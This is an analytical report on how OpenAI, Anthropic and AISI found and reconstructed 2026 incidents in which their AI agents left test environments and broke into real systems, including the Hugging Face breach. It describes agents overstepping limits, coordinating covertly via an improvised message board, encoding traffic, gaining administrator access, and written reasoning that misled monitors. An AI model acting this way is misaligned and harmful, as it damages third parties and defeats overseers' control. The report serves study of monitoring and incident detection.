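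Agents also lack most of the warning signs that make colleagues suspicious. According to the examiners, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural red flag. The most common was living beyond their means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). An agent has no salary, so colleagues cannot notice it living beyond its means.

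Those warning signs may be less useful than the 84% figure makes them seem, because examiners described them after they knew who was guilty. Many honest people also have money troubles. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are committing fraud, and that 84% of the fraudsters and 30% of the honest employees show at least one red flag. That would be about 8 fraudsters and 297 honest employees, so fewer than 3% of the people who looked suspicious would be guilty. A red flag is more useful when it leads a colleague to look at something specific, such as why one supplier wins every contract.

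An agent's written reasoning could serve a similar purpose, and it can be much more direct. Several agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that their actions were outside their task, which few fraudsters would write down at work. But a developer learns what an agent wrote only if a person or program reads the transcript, while colleagues notice a fraudster's new car without trying to. For AI agents, much of the information that might once have come from a tip will therefore have to come from routine checks.

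## How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents

OpenAI's systems had been recording its agents' unauthorised activity for about three months before the company connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face. During that time, staff came across parts of the evidence three times. Each time, they fixed the immediate problem or decided it could wait, and the agents carried on.

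Most of the evidence was in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Many of OpenAI's training and test runs had no direct access to the internet, so the company hosted its own copy of Artifactory, from which agents could install software. Agents in separate runs shared this copy and could write files to it as well as read them.

### Notes between agents in May

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own, according to OpenAI. The company had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

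Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The board stayed in use, and OpenAI does not explain what led the team to look or whom it told.

This was probably the easiest point at which to intervene. On 11 June, OpenAI began training another experimental model, designed to be highly persistent, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reports on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model had access to Artifactory and could learn from the notes that earlier agents had left there. It appears to be the model that led the attack in July.

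### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. Responders traced the sweep to a run of the ExploitGym benchmark. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

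These responders had good records, read them and understood at least roughly what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how much it mattered. The earlier formula for the chance of reconstruction has no factor for that kind of misjudgment. If half the people who recognise an episode decide that it needs no further inquiry, the 28 reconstructions per 100 episodes in the earlier illustration fall to 14.

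The decision is easier to understand given that OpenAI was running a test in which agents attack software. Its staff had a ready explanation for activity that looked like an attack. The same port sweep from an accounting program would have been much more alarming.

But whoever decides whether to pause a run does not need to believe that it is dangerous. Pausing is worthwhile whenever:

(chance that the run is dangerous) × (harm if it continues) > cost of pausing

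Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in lost time and a dangerous run causes $10 million of harm on average. Staff should pause if more than 1 in 500 such alerts is dangerous. They would be wrong nearly every time but still save money overall. If the potential harm is this large, staff who pause only when they think danger is likely are setting the threshold far too high.

OpenAI's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test that the agents were doing anything unintended, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those researchers might have judged the alert differently, since they knew what ExploitGym required.

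### The outage of 4 July

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. Nine days had passed since agents first gained administrator access.

Responders then quickly took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to Artifactory's developer. This would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in, because responders found out how the intruder got in and how to close the gap.

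The intruders were a group of OpenAI's own agents, which were sharing what they learned across runs that were supposed to be separate. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Evidently, neither the team that saw it in May nor the responders who found it in June had made them aware of it.

Rebuilding the server also cleared the board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents lost their notes, but investigators still had some evidence, because OpenAI could later date files that agents had written before the rebuild. Anyone who thought to look could have read those files on 5 July. They included credentials and results that agents had passed to one another, so a careful reader would probably have realised that the agents were cooperating.

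OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repair had closed one route to the internet but had not changed what the agents were trying to do. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### What Hugging Face detected

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, collected more credentials and copied private data. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

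Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a routine check. Its monitoring uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals revealed the break-in.

Correlating signals matters because several together can be strong evidence even if each is too weak to act on. Suppose the odds of an attack at a given moment are 1 to 10,000, and a certain kind of odd event is five times as common during an attack as at other times. One such event raises the odds only to 1 to 2,000, which is too low to justify an urgent response. Six such events, if independent, multiply the original odds by 5^6, or 15,625, making an attack more likely than not.

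Hugging Face seems to have made this connection late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals' priority stayed too low and nobody put them together in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, similarly writes for the training organisation SANS that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

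The timing may also have contributed. The busiest day of the attack, with 44% of the actions investigators recovered, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests this had not always happened before.

Even so, the company ended the intrusion about two and a half days after the agents first got data out of its servers. In Mandiant's data, organisations that found intruders themselves took a median of 9 days just to detect them. But detection that is fast by human standards can still be too slow for agents. These agents had gone from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

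The same problem was harder to solve by correlating signals at OpenAI, because the signals in May, June and July were weeks apart and reached different people. No monitoring system combined them, and nobody who could have recognised the pattern seems to have known about all three.

### Rebuilding the attack from its logs

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect.

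They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. A company that had not prepared such a model could lose time here, even with a triggering incident and good records.

A fuller reconstruction followed later in July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Many of the records came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a test environment that another company's customer had left open to the internet, and directed the attack from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and matched them with its own platform's logs.

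About 4,900 of the recovered actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown little of this activity. If the agents' logs had disappeared before anyone collected them, the account would probably have started on 11 July and left out the cause.

Some of the evidence was also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Investigators recovered the rest after decoding the traffic. A routine check that searched only for readable text could therefore have missed most of this evidence, even though it was in the logs.

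Other evidence was misleading because Hugging Face did not know what the agents were for. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code on its systems, and responders could not tell this code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS. Someone at OpenAI who knew the benchmark might have recognised the code much more easily.

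### How the companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had worked out much of what the attackers did, and when and how, but not who they were. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used, and suggested it could have been either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Between them, the two companies had most of the information they needed to identify the attackers, but neither yet had a reason to compare technical evidence.

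At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and the activity was not part of that attack. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

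OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, during what began as routine clean-up. Its responders had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and found credentials for Hugging Face in them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison says this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

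A shared credential is suggestive but not conclusive, since two intruders can steal the same password. The case became much stronger because Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its own evidence.

| | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents had done | Attacked Hugging Face's systems | Attacked OpenAI's research systems |
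| Whose agents they were | Unknown | OpenAI's, from its ExploitGym tests |
| Trace of the other company | The name of OpenAI's server | Credentials for Hugging Face |
| Traces that both companies had | Two stolen credentials and the storage account | Two stolen credentials and the storage account |

If OpenAI had not received the alert of 19 July, Hugging Face might still have identified the culprit from the server's name. It had already brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. But it would have had to recognise the name as OpenAI's and then persuade OpenAI to search its test records. Because of the alert, OpenAI's staff were already searching them.

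The exchange also suggests that AI developers could easily improve how they respond when a company discloses an attack by unknown agents. They could check the addresses, accounts and credentials involved against their own logs, without waiting for a reason to suspect their models. If OpenAI had done this on 17 July, it might have made the connection three days sooner, provided that Hugging Face had already extracted those details.

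### Tracing the activity back to spring

OpenAI then worked backwards through its records. By the time it published its technical report on 26 August, it had traced the notes to 12 May and the first file that agents were known to have written to Artifactory to 20 April. That file was 91 days old when the companies made the match.

The search also turned up an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated task had found Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public. The agents used these credentials to create a repository and set up a relay for reaching the internet. OpenAI found no evidence linking this incident to the July attack. METR's proposal was meant to produce further discoveries of this kind.

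On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had fully reconstructed the earlier activity by then, it might have found and removed that material.

### The case for routine monitoring

This case can also be interpreted as a success for routine monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and Hugging Face's monitoring found the break-in, all without prior suspicion of the agents. The case is therefore evidence against the narrow reading of the claim that a triggering incident is necessary. The agents also took little care to avoid human attention, and on this interpretation they would have been caught much sooner if staff had acted on the first alert.

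This is right about the first look at the evidence. OpenAI had triggers, and neither company needed a tip from an insider. But the monitoring mostly detected side effects, such as a port sweep, an overloaded server and odd account activity. It did not flag the communication that let the agents work together.

The agents began leaving notes on 12 May, and the earliest alert OpenAI describes came 46 days later, when an agent scanned the network. Until then, only the internal team is known to have noticed the board, in May. Writing notes with a login OpenAI had supplied apparently looked too much like normal use to trigger an alert.

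The second board was much busier, and monitoring still missed it. Forlini reports that agents sent a total of 70,000 messages, yet OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert of 19 July. Even heavy activity can go undetected if it doesn't affect anything the monitoring system measures.

The case is therefore evidence that routine monitoring can find agents that scan networks, crash servers or take over accounts. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would find agents that only exchanged notes, and it suggests such agents could have kept doing so for a long time.

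### Whether earlier signals should have been enough

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, uses "should have" instead, so there OpenAI admits a failure of judgement as well as a missed opportunity.

The company had time to respond. The internal team saw the board about 46 days before the Hugging Face breach, the port-sweep alert came 14 days before, and the outage alert came 6 days before. Even after the outage alert, keeping the tests closed until someone had read the agents' notes could have prevented the attack.

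However, these signals look clearer in hindsight. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that month and how many were harmless. If there were hundreds, the mistake was probably more in the rules for handling alerts than in one person's judgement, but the decision is harder to defend if there were only a few.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Both statements could be true, since the attack could have been predictable even if other laboratories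 face the same problem.

OpenAI could also have noticed the agents' behaviour more directly, by using automated monitors to read their written reasoning. Before the attack, it already used such monitors in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and a later trial of its automated review system also flagged many of the agents' actions. Both results may somewhat overstate what OpenAI would have caught, because it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

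An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the tests, and on 27 June nobody did. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This brings the rule closer to the cost calculation above, because uncertainty is now a reason to pause instead of continue.

A more recent episode suggests that the change may not have been enough. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its restricted environment during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

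## What AI developers found when they searched old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to ask whether its own models had done anything similar. Nothing inside Anthropic had prompted the question, although its models had already broken into real organisations, in one case about six months earlier, and it had the transcripts of those intrusions on file.

### Anthropic's first search

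Anthropic began its search on 23 July with the records of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet. Staff found runs in which Claude may have done so, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, they had identified three intrusions across six runs.

All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's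 systems. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, realised the target was real and stopped.

A routine check can evidently stop a harmful act without prompting a reconstruction. PyPI, the public repository where Mythos 5 published its package, caught that part of the incident and automatically removed the package within about an hour. But the removal did not lead anyone to investigate Anthropic's agents, and Anthropic told PyPI's team what had happened only after its own search.

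Anthropic's routine checks included monitoring some high-risk tests as they ran, but automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling can easily miss something this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to review about 39% of the runs, or 55,000.

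The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

### The case that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which dated from January 2026. Staff were gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation when they came across a set that the July search had missed. The runs in that set had also had internet access.

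The intrusion involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times and, between those attempts, broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information.

The July search was quick partly because Anthropic used an AI agent to do it. Anthropic accepted this because it had many transcripts to search and wanted to disclose any incidents soon. The speed helped the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, but it left the oldest case undiscovered for several more weeks. Anthropic might not have looked again if it had not needed to prepare files for METR.

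It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from training runs and from agents working for other agents. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

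That result does not rule out milder cases. A separate automated review of Anthropic's recent internal tests had already found configuration mistakes that models made use of, but none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By 9 September the company had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. AI had helped Anthropic find three intrusions in a day, but seven weeks later its researchers still disagreed about some of the causes.

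### AISI's smaller search

AISI had only 122 runs to review after its alert on 28 July, and it stopped all of them within an hour. The alert quickly led staff to one run in which an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Over the following days, AISI examined all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them.

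Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get the malicious code accepted, which failed because the project's maintainer refused it.

Misconduct this common is easy to find by reading at random. Even with no alert to guide it, AISI would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the ten by reading 20 of the 122 runs at random. Anthropic would have had less than a 0.1% chance of finding one of its six with a random sample of the same size.

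AISI might also have found the behaviour through its routine transcript reviews. In July, it said it manually reviews transcripts from all its published capability tests to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores. It is unclear whether this test, which compared two simulated networks, would have received the same review. If it had, reviewers might have recognised the attacks on real people, but probably later than 28 July.

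The discovery also led AISI to start auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. It does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether July was the first time this happened.

### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of its tests, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Here too, the fictional target shared a name with a real site. On 6 August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Meta said the case was similar to those at other companies, according to a statement reported by CTV News.

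The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic's notice led Irregular to check the tests it had run for other developers. If so, OpenAI's disclosure of one incident helped reveal another involving its own models. Sharing a tester seems to have exposed these companies much as sharing an auditor with Enron exposed Arthur Andersen's other clients. A developer that had never used Irregular would have gained much less from the check.

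These cases also show that a developer may not find every incident by itself. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident at Irregular, and AISI told it about its model's part in the AISI incident. The testers ran the agents on their own systems, so a search of OpenAI's internal records might have found neither. Developers that provide models to outside testers need those testers to search their own records as well.

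### How a two-stage scan can miss a case

Anthropic's first filter still left 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At half an hour each, they would take 4.6 million hours. A two-stage scan makes the search feasible by applying a quick test to every transcript and a more careful one to those the first test selects.

Anthropic's first stage searched the transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, a check that a simple program can run quickly. It flagged about 1.9% of them, and Claude then judged whether each flagged transcript contained something serious.

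The chance of finding a case is the product of the two stages' catch rates:

Overall catch rate = (share of cases that pass the filter) × (share of those that the reader recognises)

If the filter passes 95% of cases and the reader recognises 80% of those, the scan finds 76%. Improving the reader can raise this to 95% at most, because neither Claude nor a person reads the cases that the filter rejects. In Anthropic's scan, the filter rejected about 472 million transcripts.

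The first filter should usually be too loose rather than too strict, because a harmless transcript that gets through uses only a little computing time, while a real case that is rejected is lost. Even a perfect filter for internet access could miss an agent that corrupted training data or tampered with files on the company's own computers, since its transcript might contain no public address. Those are among the actions that worry Cotra most, because no outside victim would report them.

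Developers can search without a keyword filter by having an AI read everything, as Anthropic did for a different problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left certain safety filters off for eleven months on platforms where outside contractors evaluated its models. To check for misuse by the contractors, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

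Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse.

Setting aside the exercises saved little reading and carried some risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job doing that work. The random sample of 30 was a sensible but small precaution. Even if all 30 were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse without making that result very surprising. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that similar problems it did not know about were more likely to exist.

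### Estimating what a search missed

A developer can measure how much a search misses by planting cases in the records and counting how many the search finds. The planted cases have to go in before the first stage, or they will test only the second. Then:

Estimated real cases = real cases found ÷ share of planted cases found

Suppose staff plant 50 realistic transcripts of covert activity, and the search finds 40 of them along with 12 real cases. The search caught 80% of the planted transcripts, so the estimated number of real cases is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, and about three remain hidden.

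Testing a search with planted cases works only if they are as hard to find as real ones. Staff can only plant the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, and they may make them too obvious. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the search would find unfamiliar behaviour. The people running the search should also not know which cases are planted, or they may adjust it until it finds them.

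Anthropic's large scan included something like this test, because it covered four incidents that the company already knew about, and it found all four. That is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew what the four incidents looked like when they ran the scan, which probably made those incidents easier to find than unknown ones.

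The other method compares two separate searches of the same records. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds *n*₁ cases, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* cases appear in both, then:

Estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The second search's finds test how thorough the first was. Suppose one team finds 30 cases and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, so its catch rate is about 60%. Its 30 cases should then be about 60% of all cases, so the total is about 50. The teams found 38 different cases between them, so about 12 remain unfound.

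For Anthropic, the July search found three incidents, the later scan found four, and three appeared in both:

3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4

Taken literally, this means there were four incidents in total and Anthropic has found them all. But the formula works only if the searches were independent, meaning that a case found by one search was no more likely than any other case to be found by the second. Anthropic's searches weren't independent, because its staff planned the later scan after finding all four incidents and both searches looked for internet access. The searches also covered different sets of records.

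The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same kinds of cases. Suppose there are 20 cases, of which ten are easy to find and ten are hard. Each search finds nine of the easy cases and one of the hard ones. If chance alone decides which ones, the searches will have about 8.2 cases in common on average, and the formula gives 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 12, which leaves out most of the hard cases. If neither search can find a certain type of case, the estimate will not include any cases of that type.

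The numbers are also too small for a reliable estimate. If the later scan had found one new intrusion as well as the four, the estimate would have been 5. If it had found that new intrusion but missed one of the original three, the estimate would have been 6.

A better comparison would use searches that fail in different ways. One team could have an AI read transcripts while another looked for unexpected connections in network logs, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished. METR could also help, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts outside the period of the known incidents.

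### Testing monitors on known incidents

Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also searched its old records and found many episodes that nobody outside the company could have noticed. Its automated reviews of training runs showed that some agents had used improvised ways of communicating and others had probed the computers they were running on. OpenAI describes one agent that took full control of its test computer to change the time on a social media post. Training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour, and the most serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run.

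OpenAI then tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the attack itself. One of these, auto-review, has a second AI model check certain actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI offers it to customers who use its coding agent but had not applied it to the ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs involved, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

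This is good evidence that the dangerous actions were recognisable. Another model could have flagged them as they happened, so OpenAI's staff would not have needed to read millions of records to find a few ambiguous clues. An attack like this also takes many actions, so a reviewer that misses some of them can still raise an alarm.

But OpenAI tested auto-review on runs it already knew were bad. It gave no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how useful the alarms would have been. If auto-review flagged 80% of dangerous actions but also 40% of harmless ones, a flag would only double the odds of danger. The missing rate is a particular problem in cybersecurity tests, where an agent is supposed to attack things and its permitted actions may look dangerous too.

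Anthropic's tests on its own incidents show that a perfect catch rate can be misleading. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three of the main incidents. However, they were triggered by the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many actions from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use these filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. A filter that stops every exercise does not help investigators identify the few that go wrong.

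Anthropic also tested two more selective tools: the "auto mode" check in its coding product, which can block an agent's actions, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The table shows the share of actions each would have blocked or flagged.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but no share given |
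| Offline monitor without the model's written reasoning | About 50% | – | None |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model only because of what that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

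A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate a transcript if either run flagged it. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms. Such errors by AI readers also affect retrospective searches, since Claude was the reader in the second stage of Anthropic's large scan.

OpenAI also had the advantage of hindsight when it tested the monitors that read agents' reasoning. It acknowledges using what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at finding the types of behaviour involved. A fairer test would fix the monitor's design first, then run it on a mixture of harmless runs and incidents its designers had never seen. AISI's 122 runs, 10 of them bad and 112 apparently harmless, would be a good test for other developers' monitors.

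### Searching all the time

Developers have since begun doing more of this reading continuously. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training runs and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they are used with tools. This rule would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

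Anthropic has added a program that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its offline monitor to nearly all internal use of agents.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had also used Claude to check about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). But researchers began this check after learning that Claude could cheat on such work, so they already knew what to look for.

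### Whether AI reading replaces the trigger

AI has made it worthwhile to search old records on much weaker suspicion. Suppose finding an intrusion is worth $1 million to a developer, because it can then warn the victim and fix the cause. Paying people to read 141,006 transcripts at $50 each would cost about $7 million, so the developer would need to expect at least seven intrusions to justify the search. Anthropic has found only four, so it would have lost money on a search by human readers even if it had known in advance how many they would find.

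If AI can read each transcript for $1, the same search costs $141,000 and is worth doing if the developer sees roughly a 1 in 7 chance of finding an intrusion. A rival's disclosure could easily raise the chance that high. At 5 cents a transcript, the search costs $7,000 and a chance of about 1 in 140 is enough. The developer might think the risk is at least that high in an ordinary month, in which case it should search on a schedule without waiting for news.

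Making triggers easier to act on gradually makes them unnecessary. As reading old records takes less effort, developers need less reason to search them, until a scheduled date is enough. Some developers have probably reached that point for behaviour that current monitors can recognise.

The offline monitor is the best evidence for this. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, not test runs that strayed onto the internet, yet it would have flagged two of the three incidents it was tested on. If Anthropic had been running it on those tests in the spring, it could have started reconstructing what happened without hearing from OpenAI. This partly answers the criticism in the congressional letter, although it also means Anthropic had not applied a useful kind of check to the tests that needed it.

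A trigger gives investigators a reason to spend money, but it also shows them what to look for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to look for internet access in tests that were supposed to have none, a combination it had not thought to test for before. An AI reader can look for anything unusual without such a hint, but millions of transcripts contain a great many unusual things. For covert activity of a kind nobody has yet described, AI reading has mostly made searching cheaper once somebody knows what to look for.

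People still have to act on what the AI finds. When Anthropic checked training environments, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. Cheaper AI reading could make this worse by giving the same number of people more flags to judge.

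## Whether the records survive and can be trusted

Anthropic was able to find its January 2026 intrusion in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, a better search would have made no difference. The formula for the chance of reconstruction used a single figure for the chance that records are intact, but that chance falls over time. A late trigger is therefore less likely to lead to a reconstruction than an early one, and may come after the necessary records are gone.

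### Retention and dwell time

Suppose an organisation keeps each log for *R* days and discovers an intruder *D* days after they got in. If the intruder was equally active throughout and *D* is longer than *R*, then:

Share of the activity still on record = *R* ÷ *D*

The missing part is always the beginning, which investigators often need most because it shows how the intruder got in and whether someone else could do the same.

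BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies used against US law firms, software providers and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's security teams, found that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. Many victims had not kept their logs that long, so evidence of the original entry was gone. Logs kept for 90 days would cover 23% of a 393-day stay and logs kept for a year would cover 93%, but neither would include the entry.

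Most intruders are found much sooner. The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, so a 90-day log is enough for a typical intrusion. It is too short for the most patient intruders, who come closest to avoiding every trigger.

Keeping logs longer would not have solved the whole problem. The BRICKSTORM intruders often worked from network appliances, which many organisations leave out of their central logging, so there may have been few logs to keep. In several cases the intruders removed the backdoor, but investigators found it in backup images of the affected systems. Yoder and colleagues also recommend checking a Windows record of logins that often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. A normal log retention policy would not have covered the backup images or the login record.

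Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*).

A six-month retention period would have been long enough to cover the first file that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory, which was 91 days old when the companies matched their evidence. It would have been too short for Anthropic's January intrusion or an average BRICKSTORM case. The rule probably wouldn't cover a developer's internal hacking tests anyway, because the systems involved are not high-risk as the Act defines the term.

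It also does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The same regulation allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its direct supervision to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, though such an order can only stop future deletions.

Storage costs are a weak reason for deleting transcripts early. At $20 per terabyte each month, a developer with 10 million transcripts of 5 megabytes each would pay $1,000 a month to keep all 50 terabytes. Protecting customers' privacy is a better reason, where it applies.

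### How complete the Hugging Face records were

Investigators reached the records of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, so deletion was a much smaller problem. Wijk and Cotra of METR worked with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

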